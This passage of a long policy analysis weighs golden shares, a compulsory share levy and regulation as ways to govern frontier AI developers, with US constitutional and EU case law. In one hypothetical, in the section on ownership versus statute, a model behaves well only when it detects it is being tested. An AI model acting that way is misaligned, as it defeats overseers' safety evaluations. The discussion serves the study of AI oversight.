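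Clause 5 is based on Britoil. The main remedy in U.S. Steel's charter is to void actions taken without consent, but voiding a release would not delete the copies. The threat of losing the whole board might make managers think harder before they release anything.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is a good test of the third veto. Under the golden share, the company would have needed consent to drop its commitment on the risk from its own models. If the clause had covered only changes that "weaken" the policy, Anthropic could have argued that the new version made the world safer overall, and a court would have had to decide. The draft avoids most of that argument by referring to individual commitments, but a company could respond by making fewer and vaguer commitments.

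The veto could also hold a company to promises that its managers make in good faith. When Anthropic went public in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and release for as long as necessary and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A golden share would let an outsider insist that the company keep its promise, though a government that did so would be applying the kind of political pressure Amodei said he would resist.

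The training veto is probably the most powerful of the four. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need about 116 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, so the holder would decide months before the model was finished. The clause counts the total operations used to train a model so that a developer cannot avoid the veto by splitting one large run into smaller ones. The clause still uses compute to estimate danger, so it has the same weaknesses as statutory thresholds.

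The list leaves out ordinary releases, in which customers use a model over the internet and the developer keeps the weights. Developers update these models often, so if the list included ordinary releases, the holder would be ruling on minor changes every few weeks. But a public owner needs some power over these releases to get the six-month delay in the example of A, B and C. It could get this power by consenting to a training run only if the developer agrees to hold back the finished model until independent testers have examined it. This condition would not cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous, because its training run would not need consent.

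Refusing consent would be expensive. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $895 billion on purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. If the payments are spread evenly, about $35 billion would fall due during a six-month ban on new training. The company could use some of the computers to serve customers, but from the first week its managers would press the holder to relent.

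### What a veto cannot do

A golden share lets its holder veto a developer's decisions, but many safety problems come from things a developer doesn't do. If a third of the company's safety researchers resign and it doesn't replace them, the holder has no decision to veto. The holder could make new hiring a condition of its consent to the next training run, but it would have to wait until the company asked for that consent.

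Anthropic's trust has more of this positive power, because the directors it elects can give managers orders. A board majority could set a budget for safety research, commission outside tests or replace the chief executive. The trust cannot give such orders itself. It acts only by electing and removing directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and directors use their own judgement once in office. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. After Sanders's levy, the fund would also hold half of the founders' and employees' special shares, so they would probably need the fund's cooperation to overrule the trust.

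A public owner that wanted to direct safety work as well as block company actions could ask for a share like Class T in every developer. That would put it in charge of all five companies, a much bigger step than holding a list of vetoes.

The holder also cannot veto what it doesn't know about. Hundreds of steelworkers at Granite City heard about the shutdown two months ahead, but a few dozen engineers could start a training run without telling anyone outside the company. Anthropic's trust is again a partial model. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. A golden share would need a broader right, because managers may start a training run or change a model without asking the board.

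Clause 4 of the draft is meant to fill this gap. Monthly computing reports would be hard to falsify for long if the holder could compare them with the company's electricity and data-centre bills. An observer on the board's safety committee would hear of problems earlier. At Anthropic, the committee's members are the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Reports from employees may matter most, since employees know about things that never reach the board's papers. None of these measures would reveal a danger that the developer had missed.

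The Standard reports that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. An owner that relied on annual elections would then need at least two elections to replace a majority of the directors, while an owner with a veto could use it from the first day.

### The commission in Sanders's bill

The levy would give the government votes and directors instead of a list of vetoes. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would use them. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the president would appoint the commission's seven members, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and the three members for labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply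 the lists for the vice-chair and the two members with experience in fund management and privacy. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

Commission members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or work for one for five years after leaving. These rules should make it harder for the industry to capture the commission, but they would also exclude most people who have recently trained a frontier model.

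The commission might be appointed late. The president has 30 days to nominate someone after receiving a list, but the leaders have no deadline for supplying the list, and the Senate has none for acting on the nomination. The levy begins after 90 days, so the fund could own half of a developer for months with nobody entitled to vote its shares, and the private shareholders would decide everything.

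Once it existed, the commission would have to place as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. The bill gives these directors five goals:

- worker welfare
- public safety
- fair competition among AI companies
- environmental sustainability
- financial solvency

Public safety, solvency and competition are not ranked, so a director could cite safety to justify voting to delay a dangerous model, or solvency or competition to justify voting to release it. Even a majority of directors from the commission would not guarantee caution.

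Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, so one who supported a ruinously expensive delay might face a lawsuit. The bill lets the commission's directors pursue the five goals even when this conflicts with the financial interests of the company or its other owners, and it bars anyone from challenging them, or the board's decision, on that ground. The clause also overrides the duty to balance competing interests that applies to directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic.

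But the clause doesn't change the duties of the other directors. At Anthropic, the three directors from the commission would need one more vote to impose a delay. The director casting that vote would still have to balance the investors' interests against the public's, and might reasonably hesitate even if the board's decision was safe from challenge. A director at a company without Anthropic's public purpose would hesitate more.

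The commission would publish its votes every quarter and a report on its boardroom activity every year. The annual report is supposed to cover the actions of each "commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner. Because of this drafting mistake, the report would cover nobody if the text were read literally.

### Could the commission slow every developer down together?

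A fund that owned half of developers A, B and C could make all three wait together. This is the main safety benefit of holding a stake in every developer, but the bill may forbid the fund from using its stakes this way.

The commission must not use its rights in two or more companies that compete in the same market "in any manner that coordinates, or has the ..." how they compete. Developers compete partly by releasing better models sooner, so if the commission voted in January for all three to hold their new models until July, it would be coordinating how they compete. The ban would apply even if the commission had a good motive, because it covers effects as well as intentions.

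The commission could argue that the ban concerns commercial matters such as prices and customers, and that Congress wouldn't have made public safety one of the commission's goals and then stopped it from dealing with a danger that all the companies share. A court might accept this, but fair competition is also one of those goals, and the bill has no exception for safety.

A more careful approach would be to apply the same safety test in every company without setting release dates. The commission's directors at A, B and C could each insist that no model good at breaking into networks is released until testers have confirmed its safeguards. If A passed in March and B in June, nobody would have fixed a common date. In addition, the ban applies to rights "attached to equity interests", and a director's boardroom vote arguably isn't one. This approach would probably survive a challenge, although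 an opponent could still argue that a common test affects how all three compete.

It would be less useful in an emergency. Suppose testers found a danger that no existing safeguard could handle, and the only sensible response was for everyone to stop training larger models until somebody understood it. The commission would have no separate test for each company to pass. It would need a joint pause, which is the clearest case of what the ban prohibits.

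The bill does not say who would enforce the ban. A shareholder who had lost money might sue, using the commission's published votes as evidence. Even a weak lawsuit could allow the models to be released if a judge suspended the delay while considering the case.

Congress could solve the problem by adding a sentence to the ban that exempts any delay or limit a named safety agency has publicly found necessary, for a fixed period such as six months. Requiring that finding would make it harder for the commission to use safety as an excuse for protecting the fund's favourite company or keeping prices high. But the agency making the finding could also issue the order itself.

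### Why not simply pass a law?

A Congress able to take half of every large AI company could also require those companies to behave safely. All four vetoes in the model golden share would work as ordinary legal duties. A statute could forbid anyone to release the weights of a powerful model, or start a very large training run, without a regulator's approval. It could also require outside tests, minimum security and prompt reports of accidents, which a veto can't do.

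Rules could also cover more developers than public ownership would. They could apply to a nonprofit without shares, a laboratory without sales or a hedge fund that uses its model only for trading. They could require a Chinese developer to meet the same standard before selling in the United States, without Congress trying to create shares in a Chinese company. A regulator could also order every developer to wait at the same time, without having to win a vote on any board.

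The main argument for ownership is that nobody can write a complete set of rules in advance. Economists call an agreement that leaves some situations uncovered an incomplete contract, and laws have the same gaps. In those situations, whoever controls the asset normally decides what to do. For example, engineers might find halfway through training that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. If no rule covers this, a regulator may need months to write one, while an owner who controls the board could stop the training run the same day.

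Public ownership may also help with work that outsiders find hard to judge. A rule that requires 30 days of safety testing can't easily require the testers to be imaginative. A private owner who saves $50 million by meeting the rule as cheaply as possible keeps the money, while a manager employed by the state keeps none of it and so has less reason to cut corners. But the manager also has less reason to invent a better test, which matters because nobody yet knows how to test for the worst dangers.

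This is a good argument for control, but none of the three holdings reliably provides it. A 5% stake leaves every unforeseen decision with the managers. A golden share is itself an incomplete contract, because its holder can veto only the decisions listed in advance. A 50% stake gives the public owner control at companies where enough private investors don't vote, and leads to deadlock at the others. The managers of a half-public developer would also still have to please private shareholders, and would probably own shares themselves, so most of the temptation to cut corners would remain.

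Congress can also fill some of the gaps in its rules by giving a regulator a general power to stop a dangerous release or training run. The government's export controls of June 2026 made Anthropic shut off two models, even though the government owned no stake in the company. A regulator would usually have to give reasons and might face a lawsuit, so it would be slower than an owner in full control. Some people will consider that an advantage when the companies are worth trillions of dollars.

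### The owner as regulator

The argument against ownership starts from the owner's interest in profits. Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $10 billion and do an expected $4 billion of damage to other people, which the company would never have to pay for. Private owners would release it. A government with no shares would refuse if it counted only the damage. If it owned half of the company, it would gain $5 billion against $4 billion of damage and might allow the release. With 5%, it would gain only $500 million and should still refuse. The temptation grows in proportion to the stake, so it is a much bigger problem for Sanders's plan than for Altman's.

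Some economists would defend the half-owner's choice because profits are a benefit too, and a regulator who ignores them will forbid some things that do more good than harm. That argument is reasonable for small, familiar risks. It is weaker for a new AI model, because the profit appears in the accounts within months, while the chance of a catastrophe is a guess that officials can easily set too low.

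Penalties would also work less well. If a regulator fined a half-public developer $1 billion, the public's own fund would bear half the cost, so the government as a whole would gain only $500 million. Cities that own water or power companies have a similar problem, because a fine takes money from the residents the rules are supposed to protect, and the regulator can hardly threaten to close the only water supply. According to CBS News, congressional Democrats already have a related worry that the Trump administration's equity stakes could influence permits and other regulatory decisions because there are too few safeguards.

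The conflict can also be personal. CBS News reports that Trump owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, which the White House says outside institutions manage independently. Sanders's bill would make commissioners sell their AI shares, but it would not require the same of the president who appoints them or the officials who would regulate the same companies.

Supporters of public ownership can fairly reply that private shareholders have an even stronger interest in profits and no duty to the public. Replacing half of them with a commission that must consider public safety should make a developer somewhat more careful, provided the regulator stays as strict as before. The regulator is more likely to stay strict if it is independent of both the fund and the Treasury, and if the fund's income doesn't pay for anything voters would miss, such as Sanders's annual payments.

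A golden share is the best suited of the three holdings to safety because it largely avoids the financial conflict. Its holder doesn't make money from a release or lose money from a delay. But its powers are also the easiest to write into a statute, which would cover developers without shares and which a single official could not waive. Jaguar lost the protection of its golden share in one afternoon, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature.

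## US constitutional limits on taking shares

Congress can tax a company without giving it anything in return, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Sanders's levy would give the government half of each large AI company. The government would owe those companies nothing if the courts treated the levy as a tax, and perhaps trillions of dollars if they treated it as a taking.

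No American court appears to have ruled on a tax that companies must pay in their own new shares, and Congress has had little official advice on the question. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a short Congressional Research Service briefing by the economist Eva Su, says in one sentence that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality, but it doesn't discuss their possible arguments. The briefing lists the forms that public stakes already take, including share purchases, loans, partnerships, cuts of revenue and the U.S. Steel golden share. The companies agreed to all of these, at least on paper, so these examples offer little guidance on a levy that needs no agreement.

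### The raisin case

Developers who challenged the levy would rely on a case about raisin growers. Under a 1937 farm law, a government committee could make growers hand over part of their crop for free to keep the market orderly. It demanded 47% of the crop in 2002–03 and 30% the next year. Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins in California, refused to set any aside and turned away the trucks the government sent. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

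The Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), and eight of the nine justices agreed that the raisin programme took the growers' property. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government must pay for a car it takes just as it must pay for a house. Shares are also personal property, so the same rule should protect them. Roberts held that there was a taking even though the growers kept a right to any profit left after the committee sold their raisins, especially as there was no profit in one of the two years at issue.

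The government also argued that the Hornes had accepted the programme by choosing to sell raisins, since they could have grown something else or made wine. Roberts rejected this because selling produce is an ordinary use of property, and the government can't demand 47% of the crop in exchange for permission to do it. Congress would therefore struggle to defend the levy by arguing that a company can leave the AI business.

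### The case for a tax

The government's best precedent is *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law requiring oyster packers to give the state 10% of their empty shells or the equivalent in money. The Court reasoned that the state could have taxed the packers in cash, so it could ask for the same percentage in shells. Justice Sotomayor relied on this case in her *Horne* dissent. If she is right, Congress can collect in shares any tax it could collect in dollars, and doing so would not be a taking because ordinary taxes are not takings.

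Roberts gave two reasons why the oyster case didn't help the government. The packers had not disputed Maryland's power to tax their business, and under state law the oysters had belonged to Maryland before anyone harvested them. No law gives the government ownership of AI models the way Maryland's law gave the state ownership of its oysters, although the U.S. Senate bill calls AI "a public resource".

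Maryland also let the packers pay in money, whereas Sanders's bill requires newly issued shares, so even a developer with plenty of cash would have to give up half of its equity. Those shares come with votes and board seats, while the oyster shells gave Maryland no say in how the packers ran their businesses. The challengers' strongest point is probably that the levy would give the government control of companies and, for years, perhaps very little of the spending money that taxes normally raise.

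A court could decide that Congress was acquiring companies without paying for them, even though the bill uses the word "tax". The Supreme Court looked past Congress's wording in 2012, when it upheld a payment for going without health insurance as a tax although the law called it a penalty.

Congress could strengthen its case in court by letting companies pay in cash. A law that required 5% of a company's shares or their market value would look much more like Maryland's. But this option would reopen the coverage gap, because Alphabet could pay the money and keep the public owner out, as could any developer able to borrow it. The developer most anxious to avoid a public vote on its releases would have the strongest reason to pay.

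A smaller levy could still be a taking. In *Loretto* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a cable television box on a small corner of her roof. If forcing a company to issue shares is a taking, a compulsory version of Altman's 5% plan would require compensation, as would Sanders's 50% levy.

Size could matter more if the levy is a tax. The Supreme Court said in 1916 that a tax might be so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscation, though courts have hardly ever struck down a federal tax for this reason. The rate in Sanders's bill would be unusual. A federal tax that began in 1917 charged corporations 50 cents a year for each $1,000 of their capital stock's value, a thousandth of that rate.

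### Which kind of tax?

Even if the levy is a tax, collecting it in this form may be unconstitutional. Congress must divide direct taxes among the states in proportion to their populations, while indirect taxes need only follow the same rules throughout the country. Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Upholds Mandatory Repatriation Tax in Moore* describes direct taxes as those on people or property and indirect taxes as those on activities or transactions.

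Dividing the levy among the states by population would make it absurd. Suppose two states with equal populations each had to supply $5 billion in shares. If one state's AI companies were worth $1 trillion and the other's $10 billion, the first state's companies would give up 0.5% of their value and the second's 50%. A state with no AI companies could not pay at all. Justice Thomas's dissent in *Moore v. United States* (2024) illustrates the same problem with a tax on houses. A court that classified the levy as a direct tax would therefore end it in practice.

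Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise, a kind of indirect tax, on "systemically important AI activity". Older cases give this label some support. In Hylton v. United States (1796), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on carriages, and three justices suggested that only taxes on land and taxes of a fixed sum per person were direct. Later courts treated taxes on running an insurance company and on doing business as a corporation as indirect. The Court also upheld a stamp tax on sales of stock certificates, according to Chan Robles Virtual Law Library.

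The follow-up levy fits that last case fairly well, because a company owes it only when it issues shares to someone else. The initial levy is harder to defend because it looks a lot like a tax on property. AI sales determine whether a company owes it, but the amount depends entirely on the company's value. Two companies might each sell $300 million of AI services a year, while investors value one at $2 billion and the other at $900 billion. The first would give up shares worth $1 billion and the second shares worth $450 billion.

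The most recent major case on federal taxing power, *Moore v. United States* (2024), leaves the question open. Charles and Kathleen Moore owed $14,729 in tax on profits that a foreign company had earned but never paid out to them. Seven Supreme Court justices voted to uphold the tax. The majority reasoned that the company had received the income and that Congress could treat it as belonging to the shareholders. The majority also stressed that its ruling was narrow, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, and expressly left aside "taxes on holdings, wealth, or net worth", according to the Tax Foundation.

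*Moore v. United States* does little to support Sanders's proposed levy, because a company earns no income by issuing shares to the Treasury. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts only income taxes from the rule that direct taxes be apportioned among the states by population. Congress would have to persuade the Court that the levy is a tax on the business of AI and uses the company's equity only to measure the amount owed.

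### Dilution

The government could argue that the levy differs from the raisin programme, which took actual raisins from growers, because investors would keep all their existing shares. It could add that laws often lower share prices without taking the shares.

The problem with this argument is that a share is a claim on a fraction of a company. An investor who owned 0.1% would be left with 0.05%, and the government would gain exactly what private holders lost. When a regulation lowers a share price, by contrast, the government doesn't normally gain the lost value.

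A tax case, *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920), supports the investor. Standard Oil of California had given its shareholders one new share for every two they held. The Supreme Court ruled that Myrtle Macomber's extra shares were not income, because she owned the same proportion of the same company as before. By the same reasoning, a shareholder who keeps the same number of shares but ends up with half the proportion has surely lost something.

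A court that followed *Horne* closely would probably decide that the government had acquired property, even if no existing shares changed hands. It would also have to decide whether that property had belonged to the company or to its shareholders, since the company would have the same assets as before but its shareholders would have lost half of their claim on them. The best-known dispute about a compelled dilution depended largely on this distinction.

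### AIG

In September 2008 the insurer AIG was close to bankruptcy after guaranteeing enormous amounts of mortgage debt. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered it an $85 billion loan but demanded a 79.9% stake as part of the terms. AIG's board accepted. The government received voting preferred stock, which it later converted into common stock and sold.

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, was run by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg. It sued for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders, according to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. US* (2017). Starr objected to the government's stake and to a 2009 reverse stock split, in which AIG turned every 20 existing shares into one. Because the split left the limit on how many shares AIG could issue unchanged, it made room for the government's common stock. Sanders's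 bill would make room more directly, by overriding any such limit in a company's charter.

The trial judge ruled partly for Starr in June 2015. Wheeler (2015), in *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA*, held that the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend to AIG but not demand equity in return. He called the stake an illegal exaction. By his definition, which the American Bankruptcy Institute quotes, the government commits one if it makes a lawful action conditional on receiving property that no law lets it demand.

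But Wheeler awarded the shareholders nothing. *Starr International Co. v. United States*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, so the shareholders had suffered no economic loss. Wheeler also rejected the claim about the reverse split. Brookings called the ruling the first decisive court rebuke of a government response to the financial crisis, but expected its practical effect to be limited.

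On appeal in May 2017, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, held that the shareholders had no right to sue over the stake because any claim belonged to AIG. AIG's board had decided in 2013 not to sue. The court set aside Wheeler's ruling that the stake was illegal, without deciding whether he was right.

This makes the Congressional Research Service's remark that shareholders might challenge the levy look optimistic. The developers themselves would have to sue, and their boards would have much more reason to do so than the board of a company the government had just rescued. They would also have reason to sue quickly, because the fund's directors could block a vote to sue the government once they held half of the seats. A private shareholder could try to sue on the company's behalf, as Paisner did at Intel, but would first have to get past that board.

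Calling the levy a tax also makes it harder to challenge, because the Anti-Injunction Act generally stops taxpayers from suing to block collection of a federal tax. They have to pay first and then seek a refund. The Hornes could contest their fine without paying it, but a developer might have to issue its shares and spend years trying to get them back, during which the fund could vote them. If the fund used its votes to delay a model for six months and then lost the case, a court could cancel the fund's shares but could not undo the delay.

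The finding that AIG's shareholders lost nothing would be of little use to the government in a case against a financially healthy developer. Anthropic had no trouble raising money in November, so the government could hardly claim that Anthropic's shares would have been worthless without public help.

Wheeler's reasoning also matters for bargained stakes, even though his ruling no longer stands. Suppose the government refused to approve a model unless its developer gave it 5% of its shares. The developer could agree, release the model and then claim that no law allowed the government to demand the shares. The developer's agreement to the deal might not defeat that claim. The American Bankruptcy Institute points to an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court noted that a company and the government were "not on equal terms". Congress could protect such deals by expressly authorizing them, which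 would also help settle the dispute over the government's authority in the Intel deal.

### What compensation would cost

When the government takes property, courts normally set compensation at its market value at the time of the taking. For Anthropic, the valuation of about $1.5 trillion at its November 2026 listing is a reasonable starting point. The cash required depends on whether the government pays existing shareholders or puts the money into the company in exchange for new shares.

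| Government's fraction of Anthropic | Paid to existing shareholders | Paid into the company |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $75 billion | $79 billion |
| 50% | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The second column of payments is larger because the government would own part of the money it paid in. If it put $1.5 trillion into the company for half of the shares, the company would be worth $3 trillion and the old shareholders' half would be worth $1.5 trillion, the same as before. In both cases the government would get assets worth what it paid, so it would not be poorer on paper, but it would have to raise the cash.

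If the government borrowed the money to pay full price for the fund's estimated $7 trillion of shares, interest at 4% would use up $280 billion of the $350 billion Sanders wants to distribute each year. That would leave about $200 per person instead of $1,000.

The valuation date could change the government's cost by hundreds of billions of dollars. If fear of the levy cut Anthropic's value from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion before the levy took effect, half of the company would cost $500 billion instead of $750 billion. The old shareholders would object that the government was profiting from its own threat. A footnote in the Supreme Court's raisin decision describes a case in which the Court ignored a rise in land prices caused by speculation about what the government would pay. The shareholders would argue that a court should also ignore a fall caused by the levy.

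The government might also try to subtract any benefits to the shareholders from what it owes them. Justice Breyer wanted a lower court to consider whether the raisin programme had raised the price of the raisins that growers kept. If it had, he thought, the government might owe them less or even nothing. The majority refused to offset general benefits from regulation, so a court would be unlikely to reduce the payment on the ground that public ownership had, for example, made customers trust AI more.

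### Other limits on Congress and the president

The president could not impose a share levy alone. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Government Corporation Control Act also bars federal agencies from creating or acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it. Taking a small stake in an ordinary business probably doesn't breach this rule, but setting up a government company to hold AI shares would probably require Congress's approval.

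Congress also cannot pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. A levy on five companies listed by name would invite this objection. Sanders's bill uses general criteria, but one of its findings accuses "oligarchs" of having "essentially stolen" the work of millions of people, and a company's lawyers would quote this as evidence that Congress meant to punish. The objection would probably still fail. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected it in a challenge to the TikTok law, even though that law named the app's owner, because the court saw the law as a security measure rather than a punishment.

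The commission that would run the fund also has constitutional problems. The bill allows a commissioner to be removed only on a short list of grounds. The same list has long appeared in the law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1935. In 2025, President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming any of those grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, his administration argued that such limits unlawfully restrict the president's control of the executive branch, and the Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case.

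If the president could remove commissioners at will, the president could in practice direct half the votes in every large AI company. The rule that the president must choose commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders could also be challenged, because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate such officials.

### Would a veto be different?

A law limiting what developers could do with their models would be much safer from a takings claim than one that took their shares. Even the Hornes accepted that the government could ban raisin sales without automatically owing compensation, although a ban might have cost them just as much. Roberts agreed that the Constitution distinguishes between regulating property and acquiring it.

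Courts usually judge limits on the use of property by the test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case in which New York City had stopped a railway company from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They consider how much the rule costs the owner, whether it interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations for the investment, and what kind of action the government has taken. If a six-month delay cost Anthropic $10 billion, the loss would be less than 1% of its listing value. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that bans on building around Lake Tahoe, which lasted 32 months in total, were not automatically takings.

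A permanent ban on a finished model would be harder to defend, especially if the developer had spent billions of dollars training it. But in an earlier case about beachfront land, the Court said that owners of personal property should expect new rules that might make it worthless. Developers that have publicly warned about their products' dangers would struggle to argue that regulation was unexpected. A free speech claim might be stronger, particularly against a ban on publishing a model's weights.

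These arguments work best for a veto that Congress gives to a regulator. If Congress instead forced a developer to issue a golden share, the developer could argue that the government had acquired property, however small. Courts generally base compensation on what the owner has lost, so the amount could far exceed the $1 that a state commission set for the landlord in *Loretto*, even if the share pays nothing and cannot be sold. If the veto made investors value Anthropic 5% lower, its owners could claim $75 billion, the same amount they would lose if the government took 5% of the shares.

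Congress might avoid a takings claim by requiring a licence to release a powerful model and making the golden share a condition of the licence. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court let the government require pesticide makers to disclose trade secrets before they could sell their products. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), Chief Justice Roberts refused to extend that reasoning to raisins, which he called "a healthy snack" rather than a dangerous product. A model that can break into computer networks is more like a pesticide in this respect, because it can cause serious harm.

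A licence condition would still need to fit the danger. When a landowner applies for a building permit, the government can demand some property rights in return, but only if the demand is related to the building's effects and roughly proportionate to them. If courts applied a similar standard to AI licences, a demand for test results would be the easiest to justify. A veto over dangerous releases would also be clearly connected to the risk, but a 5% claim on the developer's profits would have almost no connection to it.

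## European court rulings on golden shares

The European Court of Justice, which interprets European Union (EU) treaties, asks whether the rights a government holds over a company discourage investors from other countries, whereas American courts would mainly ask whether the government has to pay for the rights it takes from a developer. A government can therefore lose in the European court even if it created its golden share before it sold the company, as Britain did.

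*Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice* describes how, for more than a decade, the Court consistently ruled against governments that kept special rights in privatized companies. European lawyers use "golden share" loosely, so the term can cover a law that gives a state extra power over a company without any special share. Belgium won the only clear victory for golden shares, and its case is the best guide to what a European government could do with AI developers.

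### What the treaties protect

Article 63 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, or between member states and other countries. Buying shares counts as moving capital, as when ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral in 2025. A French law that made such an investment less attractive would be a restriction, even if it treated French and Dutch investors alike. *Turn of the Tide*, an article about the first golden share rulings, argues that by reviewing even rules that don't discriminate, the Court has severely reduced governments' power to regulate markets on their own.

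Article 49 protects freedom of establishment, which is the right of people and companies from one member state to set up or control a business in another. It matters most for controlling stakes, and it doesn't protect American or Chinese investors. In most golden share cases the Court found a breach of the rules on capital and then saw no need to examine establishment separately.

Article 345 leaves each country free to choose its own system of property ownership, so a member state may keep its railways public or nationalize its electricity companies. Several governments argued that if they could own a whole company, they could also keep a small part of the control. The Court disagreed, holding that Article 345 doesn't exempt a state from the other treaty rules once private investors can buy in.

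In the French case, the Commission, the EU's executive, said the dispute was about the state controlling how private people shared ownership among themselves, not about the state holding a controlling stake of its own. A company that the state owns outright has no private shareholders whose rights a veto could weaken, because nobody can buy its shares. A golden share leaves the company's shares on the market but makes them less useful to whoever buys them.

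Nationalization still has to meet some conditions. In 2013 the Court held that Article 345 allows the Netherlands to ban private ownership of its energy grids, but that the ban still restricts the movement of capital and needs a justification. The reasons for choosing public ownership can count towards that justification. The European Convention on Human Rights would normally require a government to compensate the owners as well. France might therefore find it easier to defend legally a purchase of all of Mistral, which investors valued at €11.7 billion in 2025, than a free veto over the company.

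### Portugal and France

The European Court of Justice decided its first three major golden share cases on 4 June 2002. One concerned Portugal's privatization laws, which limited foreign ownership of certain companies and required anyone seeking more than 10% of the votes to get the finance minister's approval. The companies were in banking, insurance, energy and transport, according to a press release from the Court.

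In *Commission v Portugal* (2002), Portugal told the European Court of Justice that its policy was not to use its limit on foreign investors against those from other member states. It didn't try to justify the limit itself. The judges replied that officials can change a policy whenever they like, which leaves investors unsure of their rights. The court would give the same answer to a minister who promised to use a broad veto only against dangerous AI models.

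The government defended the approval rule as a way to choose strategic partners, strengthen competition and modernize production, and also cited the state's financial interests. The judges held that "economic grounds can never serve as justification" for such restrictions. That would be a problem for most American proposals for public stakes in AI, which aim mainly to share the profits.

France had a better reason for holding a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine: it wanted to keep petrol flowing in a crisis. The minister had to approve any holding that rose above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company. He could also oppose the sale or pledging of a majority stake in four subsidiaries, including those in Gabon and Congo. France argued that in an emergency it would need to requisition Elf's foreign oil, and could do so only if the company's headquarters stayed in France.

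In *Commission v France* (2002), the European Court of Justice accepted that securing oil supplies was a legitimate aim. But the decree mentioned only "the national interest", so investors couldn't know when the minister would grant or refuse approval. The Court rejected the right to oppose sales of the subsidiaries for the same reason, although that right didn't require prior approval. During the dispute, France had offered to require approval only for holdings that might disrupt oil supplies. The Commission thought this inadequate, so the Court ruled on the original text.

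### Why Belgium's rights survived

The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) describes two powers attached to Belgium's golden shares in SNTC, which owned the country's main energy pipelines, and in the gas company Distrigaz.

The first concerned the pipelines and other strategic assets. A company that wanted to sell them, pledge them to a lender or use them for something else had to notify the energy minister beforehand. It didn't need approval, but the minister could object within 21 days, and only if the plan harmed the national interest in energy.

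The second concerned decisions by the board. Two government representatives attended its meetings but could not vote. If they thought a decision conflicted with the country's energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision. The minister then had eight working days to act, after which the decision became final, so the government could normally delay a decision for no more than 12 working days without annulling it.

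The judges accepted that protecting energy supplies in a crisis was a matter of public security, and they gave several reasons why the Belgian system went no further than necessary.

- The companies made their own decisions, and the government had to take the initiative to object, within strict time limits.
- The powers covered only strategic assets and specific management decisions about them.
- The minister could intervene only when there was a threat to the aims of energy policy.
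- The minister had to give formal reasons, and a court could review them.

The Commission had suggested other ways to protect gas supplies, such as long-term contracts, licences or precise industry standards. The judges doubted that contracts or licences alone would let the government react quickly. They also thought that precise standards might restrict companies more than a right to object in particular cases. This reasoning helps the case for golden shares because it suggests that a narrow veto can sometimes burden companies less than detailed rules.

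Belgium's win was closer than this list makes it look. "The national interest in the energy sector" is not much more precise than the wording France used, and the duty to give reasons rested on a statement by the Belgian government that the Commission hadn't contradicted. Timing also helped Belgium. The Commission argued that a new EU gas directive already struck the right balance between competition and secure supplies, but the judges set that argument aside because the deadline for adopting the directive into national law fell after the case had begun.

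### Spain and the British airports

A 1995 Spanish law required several privatized companies to get approval before they merged, split up, closed down or sold certain assets. The Court's adviser, the advocate general, recommended rejecting the complaint against Spain, according to Agence Europe's *In "golden shares" case, Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo proposes to accept Commission action* (2003). The judges ruled against Spain anyway on 13 May 2003.

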